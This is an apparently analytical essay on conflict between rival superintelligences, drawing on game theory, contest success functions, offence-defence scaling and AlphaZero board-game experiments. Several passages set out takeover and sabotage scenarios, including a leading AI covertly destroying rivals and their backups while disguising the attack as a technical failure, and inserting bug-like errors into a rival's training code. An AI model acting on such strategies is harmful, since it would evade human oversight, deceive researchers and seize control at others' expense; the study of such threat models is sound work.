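Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and not attacking is worth 60. If a failed attack still leaves the leader with 50, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above 20%. If failure leaves it with nothing, it needs a chance above 60%, and if failure leaves it with −100, above 80%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. The follower will almost always defend itself, because it loses far less by defending than by being permanently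 defeated.

In this version of the model, if the attack takes less time than the lag plus the defence time, the leader swamps the follower, because the attack succeeds whether or not the follower defends. If the attack takes longer, the contest is strategic, because the follower's decision to defend determines whether the attack works.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let each AI choose between attacking, defending and pursuing other goals. If the leader defends, the follower's attack works only if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. In the long-lag example, the follower would have 3 days to complete an attack that takes 66. They expect the leader to attack anyway, since a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. The follower will rarely attack, because the leader may well strike first. The argument about the leader assumes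 that a failed attack does the leader little harm, so it would not apply to a rival that could retaliate heavily.

They then suppose that neither AI knows which is ahead, and argue that this makes both more likely to defend. An AI that may be behind is less likely to succeed in an attack and more likely to face one. But this uncertainty does less to prevent an attack when a follower's defence would not be ready in time. Take an AI in the long-lag example that thinks it has a 50% chance of being ahead and expects its rival to attack. It loses whatever it does if it is behind, but if it is ahead, attacking gives it everything while defending only keeps it safe, so it should attack. In the short-lag example, the same AI has a good reason to defend, because its defence would be ready in time even if it were behind.

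With more than two AIs, a leader that wants sole control has to defeat each rival before that rival can defend itself. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3, and three rivals are 10, 20 and 60 days behind. Their defences are ready after 13, 23 and 63 days, so the leader defeats only the last. Splitting its resources between several attacks would also slow each one. Having many rivals is less of an obstacle to the leader if they all run the same software, because it could then use one flaw to defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think a more varied population of AIs would make a single winner less likely.

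They discuss the remaining four assumptions but do not build full models without them. The assumption about bargaining matters a great deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model, but for conflict between AIs and people. The assumption that one attack or one defence settles everything comes from thinking about cybersecurity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model would fit an attempt to disempower humanity, which they expect to look more like a conventional war. The model might not fit a conflict between AIs over factories and power stations well either.

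### Does more investment help the attacker or the defender?

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of a successful defence. People often give it as a fixed ratio, such as $3 million of attack for every $1 million of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio may change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along a whole border costs twice as much as a wall along half of it but is far more than twice as useful, because an attacker can simply go round the half-length wall.

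They apply the same idea to software flaws. Suppose a system has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search for them at random. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker has on average A × (10 − D) / 10 flaws left to use. The table shows the results when both search equally hard. The last column gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw if each side finds exactly the number shown.

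| Flaws each side finds | Average number the attacker can use | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides usually find different ones, but the defender benefits later because it has found most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a simple model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can cover every point on the front.

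The last column is less encouraging for the defender. If each side finds nine of the ten flaws, the attacker is shut out only if both miss the same one, so an attacker that needs a single way in still has a 90% chance of success. The defender may have to find almost all the flaws before it becomes much safer.

If the defender finds and fixes every flaw in its software, the attacker's greater resources no longer matter. A leader that searches twice as hard as its follower might find all 10 flaws while the follower finds 5, which leaves 5 for the leader to exploit. If both invest more and the follower also finds all 10, the leader has none left to exploit, however hard it searches. A leader that is always twice as strong could therefore overwhelm its rival at one level of investment and reach a stalemate at another.

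In real systems, though, programmers keep adding new flaws, and fixing a flaw can take much longer than finding it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools could help attackers in the short run by increasing the amount of searching for flaws. But the defender benefits if both sides' tools tend to find the same ones. In the long run, automation should favour defence if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. A superintelligent follower might manage this, or rewrite its software to have few flaws to begin with, but it would have to do so before the leader attacks.

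Some kinds of defence let more attacks through as both sides add weapons, no matter how many they add. If a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, 1 missile in 10 gets through on average. Ten missiles would then produce 1 hit and 1,000 would produce 100, even though the defender has also fired 1,000 interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fire enough interceptors to block every path, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way. An AI with perfect software might still be unable to protect its data centres from missiles.

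Rivals may fare worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, since they can keep the peace with few weapons. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. The states do worst in between, where deterring an attack takes a lot of weapons. If heavy investment gradually shifts the advantage between AIs from attack to defence, they may have to pass through this middle range.

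### Encryption, backups, retaliation and distance

A follower doesn't have to match the leader everywhere if some defences take much less effort to set up than to overcome. Encryption is the clearest example. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Adding one more bit doubles the attacker's work but barely increases the defender's. Even a leader with a million times more computing power than its follower couldn't realistically find the key by guessing.

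But the leader would probably try something other than guessing. It might find a mathematical weakness in the encryption method, steal the key, or read the data while the follower is using it. Encryption also doesn't stop anyone from deleting a file or cutting the power, so it is much better at keeping plans and stored copies secret than at keeping an AI running.

A rival is more likely to survive a strike if it has backups. If the leader has a 95% chance of finding each copy and there are 20 copies, its chance of finding them all is only about 36%. This assumes that finding one copy doesn't help the leader find the others, which would be wrong if a single computer held a list of every location. A surviving backup also needs hardware to run on, and it may never run if the leader controls nearly all the powerful chips.

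A follower that can't block an attack might still be safe if it can retaliate. As in the earlier example of a prize worth 100, the leader does better by sharing if an attack would destroy too much of the prize, and the follower could do that damage even after losing. The Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out retaliation, because an AI that has lost in the model can do nothing more. Retaliation can deter the leader only if some means of carrying it out would survive the first strike, and the leader knows or at least suspects this. A leader far enough ahead might disable the retaliatory system first.

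Distance mainly slows physical attacks. A spacecraft usually takes more than six months to reach Mars, but a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes, so a computer there would gain little protection against intrusion from Earth. The follower would also need to have moved before the leader could stop it. Distances between stars would protect it much more. The nearest star to the Sun is just over four light years away, so an attacker here would see a target there as it was more than four years ago, and anything it sent would take at least another four years to arrive. The target would therefore have more than eight years to change the defences the attacker had observed. Dispersal could eventually make it hard for one AI to defeat all the others, but it offers little help to an AI still confined to a few data centres.

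### Could one AI quietly eliminate the rest?

An essay by A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum describes an extreme form of swamping, in which the first superintelligence destroys its rivals before anyone notices a fight. The superintelligence would first map each rival's hardware, backups and ways of copying itself. It would then attack them all at once, perhaps within seconds, using hacked robots, drones or manipulated people to reach copies not connected to any network. It would make the attack look like an ordinary technical failure, so researchers would see only an advanced AI that had stopped working for no clear reason.

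Those seconds cover only the final strike. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, attack time also includes planning, and a complete and secret attack needs a lot of planning. The leader has to find every backup, get access to each one and arrange to cover its tracks without alerting anyone. With a defence time of 3 days, it has 63 days to do this if the lag is 60 days, but only 18 if the lag is 15. A more thorough attack therefore requires a larger lead.

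The leader also can't easily know that it has found every copy of its rival. A. Nobody suggests that it might delay the attack until it was sure. But failing to find more copies doesn't prove that none exist, and a leader that waited for certainty might wait until its rival had a working defence. A. Nobody accepts that hidden or encrypted copies could survive, and expects the winner to suppress them and keep watching for more. The winner could still be in control, but the survivors' choices would affect how much effort it had to put into searching for them.

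An attack would also be hard to keep secret. Companies keep the code and data they used to train their models, so they could often rebuild a lost system and would want to know why it had failed. Delaney expects China to track American AI development closely, and any competent intelligence agency would notice a series of unexplained failures at leading companies. A. Nobody also recognises that people might notice a pattern, but replies that a true superintelligence would foresee this and avoid detection. This claim is very hard to test, because a lack of evidence would count as a sign of the attacker's skill. AI projects also fail for many ordinary reasons, so one mysterious failure would be weak evidence of an attack.

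A leader could gain a lot from a much less ambitious attack. It could slow a rival down by introducing small errors into its training code that look like normal bugs, without having to find any backups or destroy anything. In the short-lag example, the follower's defence is ready 12 days before the leader can attack, so sabotage that delayed the follower by 13 days would let the leader win. The basic model excludes this because it allows only one round. The follower could protect itself by checking its code more carefully or keeping its training systems off the internet, and these precautions would work best if it took them before any sign of an attack.

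## How much does greater size buy in a contest?

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, resources matter only because they affect timing. Economists who study conflict usually start from the resources themselves, using a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's resources into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. Even a small lead could result in swamping if a slightly larger AI would nearly always win, but the smaller AI's choices matter much more if a rival with ten times its resources would still lose one fight in five.

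### Ratios and differences

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two kinds of contest success function. The older kind comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's work on competition for political favours. If one side commits resources x and the other commits y, the first side's chance of winning is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

This is called the ratio form because the result depends only on the ratio of x to y. The exponent m, the decisiveness of the contest, sets how strongly an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning. Beckmann and Reimer (2014), in *Dynamics of Military Conflict*, interpret m as economies of scale in fighting. The table shows the leader's chance of winning.

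| Leader's resources relative to follower's | m = 0.55 | m = 1 | m = 1.3 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 59% | 67% | 71% | 89% |
| 10 times | 78% | 91% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 100 times | 93% | 99% | 99.7% | Over 99.99% |

A leader can win almost every time if its lead is huge or the contest is very decisive. A leader with ten times its rival's resources wins 99% of the time at m = 2, but one with only 10% more would need an m of about 48 to win as often. In the earlier growth example, the leader was 160,000 times as capable as the follower. If capability translated directly into fighting resources, the follower's chance of winning would be about 1 in 160,000 at m = 1 and about 1 in 730 at m = 0.55.

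The ratio form always gives the larger side less than a 100% chance of winning if the other side commits anything. Using it therefore assumes that the weaker side has some chance, so the formula can't be evidence against swamping.

In Hirshleifer's second kind, the difference form, the result depends on how much larger x is than y:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k does the job of m. The two forms can give very different answers about the same fight.

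| Leader's and follower's resources | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 67% | 73% |
| 1,000 and 950 | 51% | 73% |
| 1,000 and 500 | 67% | Over 99.99% |

The choice between the ratio and difference forms matters a lot when both AIs are growing. In the earlier example of growth with diminishing returns, the leader was at 64 and the follower at 16 after 8 months. After 40 months, they were at 1,600 and 1,296. Over that period, the leader's chance of winning falls from 80% to 55% under the ratio form with m = 1, but rises from 72% to 99.8% under the difference form with k = 0.02.

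Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to apply to fights under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective. The difference form suits fights in which the loser can hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. A follower with hidden backups is closer to the second case. In the difference form, even a side that commits nothing keeps some of the prize, because finding and taking everything takes the winner a lot of effort.

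The two forms also differ in whether peace can last. In the ratio form, if neither side has armed, either can take the whole prize by committing a tiny amount, so one of them will. In the difference form, a tiny amount barely changes the odds of winning. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side and k is 0.04. If neither arms, each expects to win 50, and any arms would cost more than they added to expected winnings, so both stay unarmed.

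Hirshleifer also works through a case where k is still 0.04 but the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66, the second commits nothing, and the first wins 93% of the time. This lopsided contest still passes the test for a strategic game, because if the second side committed 20, the first side's best reply would rise to about 86.

### When can two rivals keep coexisting?

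A fight can also change how much each side has for the next one. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) studies contestants who divide their resources between production and fighting, with no authority to stop them seizing what others have. He finds that this arrangement can last only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise, it may collapse into disorder or turn into a hierarchy. According to Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hirshleifer's model breaks down when decisiveness is above one.

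A simplified version shows why the threshold is m = 1. Suppose two AIs fight over a fixed income every round and divide it according to the ratio form. Both put the same fraction of their income into the next fight. If the leader has r times the follower's income in one round, it has r^m times the follower's income in the next. The table shows the leader's share of income if it starts with two thirds.

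| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 59% | 67% | 74% |
| 2 | 54% | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 4 | 51% | 67% | 97% |

The AIs move towards equal shares when m is below 1. When m is above 1, each win brings in resources that make the next win larger, and the leader ends up with nearly everything. At m = 1.5, even a 51 to 49 split becomes about 91 to 9 after ten rounds. This happens even if no AI improves itself, because the leader grows by taking income from its rival.

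Coexistence is already fragile when m is a little below 1. Suppose one AI always puts a 10% larger fraction of its income into fighting than its rival does. Its income settles at 1.1^(m/(1 − m)) times its rival's, which is 1.1 times at m = 0.5, about 2.4 times at m = 0.9 and about 6 times at m = 0.95. At m = 0.9, the two AIs would split an income of 100 about 70 to 30, so if each needed at least 35 to survive, the smaller one would fail even though m is below 1.

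Fighting also uses up part of what the AIs are fighting over. In an example from Beckmann and Reimer, the winner gets whatever resources neither side spent on fighting. With m = 1, two identical sides each spend half their resources. The same calculation gives a third at m = 0.5 and three quarters at m = 3, so a more decisive contest leaves less for the winner.

Unlike Hirshleifer, Hausken finds that coexistence can be stable even when m is well above 1. This can happen when the contestants are groups whose members have to be persuaded to contribute, because each member would prefer the others to do the fighting. The result may not apply well to AIs, since the loyal copies in Wei Dai's argument would behave more like the single-minded contestants in Hirshleifer's model.

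The size of the initial gap can also decide whether rivals converge. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models family lines that build up power over generations to win conflicts over resources. It uses the difference form, which rewards extra power most when rivals are close. With k = 0.02, for example, adding 10 units raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 55% if the two are level, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% if it is 200 units behind. Close rivals therefore push each other to keep building, while a distant follower gives up and the leader also has less reason to build. Under the same rules, two AIs could stay level if they started close together, but one could come to dominate if they started far apart.

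Papazyan's model is about human societies, and a follower facing permanent defeat might not give up so easily. The discouragement also depends on extra power taking more resources than it is worth, so an AI with no other use for its resources might keep building.

### Owning more and spending more

A contest success function depends on what each side commits to the fight, which may be much less than it owns. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* describe two nations competing for a prize that neither yet controls. With a prize of 100 and m = 1, each does best by committing 25, as long as both have that much. A nation with 1,000 and a nation with 25 would each win half the time and gain 25 on average after subtracting what they committed. The richer nation could commit much more, but the extra chance of winning would be worth less than the extra resources.

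If the poorer nation has only 9, it commits all of it and the richer nation commits 21. The richer nation wins 70% of the time. After subtracting what each committed, the richer nation gains 49 and the poorer nation gains 21. If both are too poor to commit 25, each commits everything it has and their gains are proportional to their resources.

In this model, fighting more effectively helps a nation far more than being richer. Suppose both nations can commit up to 25, but each unit the leader commits is ten times as effective as the follower's. Each then commits only about 8. The leader wins 91% of the time and gains about 83 on average after subtracting what it committed, while the follower gains less than 1. A superintelligence that was much better at using the same chips might therefore gain more than one that owned more chips.

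The paradox depends on the prize having a fixed value and being separate from what the nations already own. If two AIs were fighting over each other's hardware, the larger one's survival would be at stake, so it would have much more reason to use everything it had.

Lower costs don't guarantee success either. *Success in contests* (Levine and Mattozzi, 2021) gives an example in which one side can reach any level of effort more cheaply than its rival but still loses. The lower-cost side gets its first unit of effort free and pays 4/7 of the prize for each further unit. Its rival pays 3/7 for each of its first two units. A lead of one unit is enough to win for certain, and a smaller lead raises the chance of winning in proportion. In equilibrium, the lower-cost side stops after its free unit, and its rival commits two units and wins. The lower-cost side stops there because each extra unit would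 cost 4/7 of the prize but raise its chance of winning by only 1/2.

Levine and Mattozzi also prove that this can't happen if the advantage is large enough, or if one side's costs are lower by the same percentage at every level of effort. So a leader twice as efficient at everything would do better than its rival.

Even in an extremely decisive contest, the follower can have a chance if it has the resources to compete. In an all-pay auction, whoever commits more effort wins outright, and neither side gets its effort back. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides, and a unit of effort costs the follower 1 and the leader 0.5. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because each side wants to commit either slightly more than the other or nothing at all. Both sides therefore use a mixed strategy, which means they choose how much to commit at random, with fixed probabilities.

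In equilibrium, the leader chooses any amount from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The follower commits nothing half the time and otherwise chooses as the leader does. The leader wins 75% of the time and gains 50 on average after costs, while the follower gains nothing on average. If the follower could never commit more than 30, the leader could commit slightly more than 30 and be sure of winning. The leader can swamp the follower in such a contest only if it can profitably commit more than the follower's maximum.

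### Evidence from board games

The values of 0.55 and 1.3 in the first table come from experiments with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a board game by playing against itself. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used it to train about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the models ranged from one artificial neuron to thousands. Jones saved copies of the models at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games.

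Jones measured strength with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score. Ten times as much training compute raised a model's rating by about 500 points. A model with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) connects these results to the ratio form. The Elo system assumes that each player's expected score is its own strength divided by the two players' combined strength. If strength grows as a power of compute, the expected score is exactly the ratio form, with compute as the resource. The exponent is the rating gain from ten times as much compute, divided by 400, which is roughly 1.3 for Jones's models. For a player with twice its opponent's compute, an exponent of 1 would mean winning exactly two thirds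 of games, and 1.3 gives about 71%.

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero models on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to make a line of five and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They compared 1,326 Connect Four models and 714 Pentago models, and found an exponent of 0.55 in both games. At that exponent, a model with ten times its opponent's compute scores only 78%. It is unclear why the result differs from Hex, but it might be because the games are different, or because Jones varied the number of layers in the models and Neumann and Gros did not.

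These results are several years old, and the models were tiny. All of Jones's training took about 500 hours of computing time on single consumer graphics cards. The experiments show that the ratio form can describe a contest between AI systems very well, but they are weak evidence about the exponent for much larger systems.

A weaker model can partly make up for less training by thinking longer about each move. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that a model with a tenth of its opponent's training compute could match it by using about 15 times as much compute per move. If the same held for superintelligences, the outcome would depend partly on how much hardware each could use during the conflict, as well as on how each was trained.

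### Drawing the highest number

Jones describes a toy model, suggested by Paul Christiano, that gives the same two-thirds result. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. In general, a player with x draws beats a player with y draws with probability x / (x + y), which is the ratio form with m = 1.

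Jones suggests that Hex might work in a similar way, with each model choosing from a pool of strategies that grows with its compute. But he treats the resemblance as a coincidence until someone tests it in other games. The Connect Four and Pentago results don't fit the simplest version of this idea, because doubling compute in those games has the same effect as drawing only about 1.5 times as many numbers.

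In the toy model, both players draw from the same range, so a small AI might have the best idea even if its rival has many more. Suppose instead that each makes 100 draws, but the leader's numbers go up to 1.1 and the follower's only up to 1. The leader then wins more than 99.99% of the time, because at least one of its numbers is almost certain to be above 1. If a superintelligence could think of kinds of plans that its rival could never think of, a modest difference in quality might produce swamping even when the two had equal compute.

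Jones's results provide some evidence against sudden jumps in performance. He looked for jumps that might mean a model had discovered a key insight, but strength increased smoothly with compute. He adds that this might be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

### When extra size stops helping

Making a player larger can't improve its results once it plays perfectly. Jones's best Hex models matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Two perfect players who take turns going first win equally often, even if one has far more compute. Neumann and Gros found the same limit in Connect Four, where their largest models were within ten rating points of a perfect player.

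Extra compute stops helping once a model plays perfectly, but reaching that point takes much more compute in a larger game. In Hex, each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7, so a 9×9 board needed more than 100,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Extra compute also makes no difference between two models that both have too little to play better than randomly. The minimum needed to do so grew by a factor of about 4 with each extra row and column.

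In an AI contest, the ceiling on performance might be low in some areas and very high in others. A follower that has fixed every flaw in its software can't improve that kind of defence any further. But in a conflict over land, factories, energy and people's loyalties, we have no idea what perfect play would look like or how far even a superintelligence would be from it.

Draws can hide how little a strong player gains from its advantage. The best chess engines draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers often use unbalanced openings to get more decisive results. Elo ratings count a draw as half a win, so a leader that draws 90% of its games and wins the rest scores 55%. In a conflict where a draw means that both AIs survive, the follower would survive 90% of the time. The expected score doesn't show this, because a leader that won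 55% of its games and lost the other 45% would have the same score.

In some games, larger models can play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero on Checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture each other's pieces. Larger models were stronger up to a certain size, then weaker beyond it. The Oware models still had room to improve, since models trained with other settings did better.

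This probably happens because both games end with few pieces on the board, so the same simple endings recur often in training. The largest Oware models became better at judging these endings but lost some of what they had learned about openings, which matter more. This looks like a problem with one training method, and a superintelligence might well notice and correct it. Still, it shows that extra computing power may not make an AI stronger unless the AI uses it well.

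### From one battle to a campaign

At m = 0.55, a leader with twice its rival's resources wins a single battle 59.4% of the time. This small advantage can become a large one if the two fight many battles at the same odds and whoever wins the majority wins the war.

| Number of battles | Leader's chance of winning the war |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 11 | 74% |
| 101 | About 97% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% |

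For the leader to have a 97% chance of winning a single battle, decisiveness would have to be about 5. We can therefore infer little from the board-game exponents about how decisive a war would be without knowing how many separate battles it would contain.

Repetition helps the leader only if winning most of the battles is enough. If the leader has to win every battle, for example because it must destroy every backup, its chance of winning all five at 59.4% each is only about 7%. The battles also have to be independent. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether the follower's encryption has a flaw, they will all go the same way and the leader's chance stays at 59.4%.

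Earlier battles may also affect how hard each side fights in later ones. In the economist Konrad's model of a multi-stage contest, a side is more likely to win the next battle if it is stronger or closer to final victory. A few early wins, even lucky ones, could therefore make later defeat less likely. Being closer to victory matters less when the sides are more patient, and an AI with plans for the distant future might be very patient.

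At the extreme, a war consists of so many small exchanges that luck almost disappears. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described combat this way in 1916. In his equations, the stronger side always wins, which Hirshleifer treats as the limit of the ratio form as m goes to infinity. Lanchester's two laws differ on how much of its force the winner loses.

Lanchester's linear law describes fighting in which opponents meet one at a time. If the fighters are equally good, both sides lose them at the same rate, so an army of 100 defeats an army of 60 and has 40 left. The square law describes fighting in which everyone can aim at any enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting. If the fighters are equally good, the difference between the squares of the two armies' sizes stays constant. Since 100² − 60² = 80², the army of 100 wins with 80 left. To match an army twice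 its size, the smaller one needs fighters who are twice as effective under the linear law and four times as effective under the square law.

Under the square law, an army also does better if it fights all at once. If the smaller army fights as two groups of 30, one after the other, the larger army ends with about 91 left instead of 80. Beckmann and Reimer point out that no one in Lanchester's model chooses the best action. If the armies can choose whether to split up, the smaller one still can't win, but its choice affects how much of the larger army survives.

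Lanchester's laws probably fit drones better than hacking. A soldier can shoot at only one enemy at a time, but a hacker can use one software flaw to disable every computer that runs the same program. Having more computers would not protect the follower from such an attack, and having more attackers would not help the leader much.

### What board games leave out

In Hex and Connect Four, more compute improves a player's moves but doesn't give it more pieces. A larger AI in a real conflict could have better plans and more machines to carry them out, like a strong chess player who also starts with an extra queen, so the board-game exponents may greatly underestimate the advantage of size.

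Other differences between these games and a real conflict could help the smaller side. Both players in these games can see the whole board, and nothing happens by chance. In a real conflict, a hidden weapon or a lucky accident could let an AI beat a much stronger one, which would almost never happen in Hex.

Elo ratings also assume that a player who beats the winner of a match will usually beat the loser too. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which this assumption fails completely and ratings are useless. If AIs had different strengths and weaknesses, no single measure of size could predict who would win, and a smaller AI might do well by exploiting a larger one's weakness.

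Each of Jones's pairs of models played 1,024 games, so luck mostly averaged out, but a war between superintelligences might happen only once. Beckmann and Reimer argue that game theory can predict averages over many small encounters but gives limited help to a commander facing one particular opponent. They also find that the mathematics of conflict becomes very hard when it includes a series of battles with separate results, so they use computer simulations instead.

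Finally, the loser of a game of Hex keeps all its compute for the next game, whereas the winner in Hirshleifer's model gains resources. This feedback is why two rivals in the model can't coexist once decisiveness is above 1. The board-game exponents, 0.55 and 1.3, are on either side of that threshold. Even if they applied to superintelligences, we couldn't use them to determine whether two superintelligences could keep sharing the world's resources.

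## Can a weaker system hold its own against a stronger one?

In the previous section's formulas, a side's chance of winning depends on its resources. But in some games, a player can guarantee itself a minimum average result against any opponent, however intelligent, by making its moves unpredictable.

### Breaking even against any opponent

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One of them wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. If the weaker player tosses a fair coin and plays the result, its opponent wins half the time whether it chooses heads or tails, so both players average zero. A superintelligence that studied the weaker player for years would still average zero, because earlier tosses don't help predict the next one.

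The coin has to stay hidden until both players have moved. An opponent that guesses correctly with probability q wins 2q − 1 points a round on average. It gains 0.2 a round if it is right 60% of the time, and a full point if it can see the coin. (Openly committing to a move first, which helps a player in some other games, means certain defeat here.)

The minimax theorem extends this result to every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. The highest average payoff one side can guarantee itself by randomising equals the lowest average payoff the other side can hold it to. This payoff is called the value of the game.

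The fugitive from the first section shows how this works in a less symmetrical case. One bridge is safe, one has falling rocks and a 10% risk of death, and one has cobras and a 20% risk. An armed pursuer waits at one of the three. The fugitive's safest plan is to choose at random, taking the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the one with rocks 33% and the one with cobras 37%. This gives the fugitive a 59.5% chance of surviving wherever the pursuer waits. The most dangerous bridge gets the most use because otherwise the pursuer would do better to wait at one of the others. A cleverer pursuer would do no better against this plan, since even the fugitive doesn't know in advance which bridge the random choice will pick.

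### Running short of randomness

Computers can get random bits from physical noise, but a player might still have too few for a long contest. Tossing a fair coin in each of n rounds takes n random bits. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) show in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if a player is missing a fraction γ of the bits it needs, an opponent that knows its method can win at least γ points a round on average. Against a player with 60 bits for 100 rounds, such an opponent can win an average of at least 0.4 points a round.

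The opponent starts by listing every plan the player's 60 bits could produce. In each round, it predicts the move that most of the remaining plans would make, then crosses out the plans that don't match the player's actual move. If the player uses all its bits in the first 60 rounds, the opponent breaks even in those rounds and wins the other 40.

Making the list takes a lot of computing power, because 60 bits can produce about a billion billion plans. A player whose opponent has limited computing power can therefore use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a few random bits into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Budinich and Fortnow prove that the player then needs far fewer than n random bits, provided that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist.

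Most cryptographers expect that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) show in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* that if one-way functions don't exist, then in almost any repeated zero-sum game, an efficient opponent could gain at least a small advantage over a player whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Even if they do exist, a superintelligence might find a flaw in a particular pseudorandom generator, so real coin tosses are safer.

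A player with too few random bits also has to decide how to use them. Neyman and Okada's *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (2000) measures randomness by its entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to record the random choices. They had developed this approach in *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games* (1999). In one of the 2000 paper's examples, a player gets 2 for matching its opponent and nothing otherwise, so tossing a fair coin every round guarantees an average of 1. With only half a bit of entropy per round, the player can still guarantee 0.5 by tossing a fair coin in half of the rounds and playing a fixed move in the rest. Tossing a biased coin every round would guarantee only 0.22, because a coin with half a bit of entropy lands on the same side about 89% of the time.

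Randomness matters much less when both sides can gain by cooperating. Hubáček and colleagues describe a version of matching pennies in which each player gets 3 in every round where both cooperate. A player that defects can get 6 once, but its rival can hold it to −3 in every later round. Neither gains by defecting early, so they can cooperate until the last round and toss a coin only then, using one random bit each however long the game lasts. Two AIs that can gain by cooperating might likewise have little need to be unpredictable.

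### Playing against a much larger memory

A stronger AI could also remember more of what its rival has done. Game theorists study this advantage with finite automata, machines that have a fixed number of states. The machine's current state determines its move, and its next state depends on its current state and its opponent's move. For example, a machine that cooperates until its opponent defects, and then defects forever, needs two states. The number of states measures the machine's memory, because a machine with n states can distinguish at most n situations.

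*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) lets each player choose a machine at random. The two machines then play endless rounds with no further randomness. If one machine has n states and the other's size is any polynomial in n, such as n² or n^10, the larger machine's average advantage shrinks towards zero as n grows. The larger machine can keep a lasting advantage only if its size grows exponentially with n.

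Neyman gives a short proof in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. The smaller player tosses a coin n times in advance, and its machine repeats that sequence forever. Each time the sequence restarts, the larger machine's only memory of it is its current state. Suppose the sequence has 1,000 moves. From any one starting state, the chance that a machine correctly predicts more than 60% of them is at most about 2 in a billion. If the larger machine has a million states, it has a million possible starting points, so the chance that even one of them does this well is at most about 0.2%.

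A large enough machine can beat a smaller one by guessing. It plays a guessed sequence of moves until it loses, then tries another. If the smaller machine has n states, it must return to an earlier state within n rounds, so when a guess works for n rounds, the larger machine may be able to win forever by repeating part of it. In matching pennies, a random guess works for n rounds with probability 1 in 2^n. The larger machine must also guess which part to repeat, so it needs room for roughly n × 2^n guesses.

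*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) locates the threshold more precisely. If the smaller machine has k states, a rival with more than 2.001^k states can win almost every round of matching pennies once k is large. A rival with 1.999^k states still wins nearly all the time, so there is no sudden change at 2^k. If the base of the exponential is well below 2, the smaller machine can avoid complete defeat. The paper leaves open how much the smaller machine loses at each size in between.

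These results allow the larger player to choose its machine at random too. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studies a single machine playing odds and evens, which is matching pennies with numbers instead of coins. Makarov proves that about 2^n states are necessary and sufficient to beat every machine with n states, ignoring factors polynomial in n. Here, beating a machine means losing only a finite number of rounds to it.

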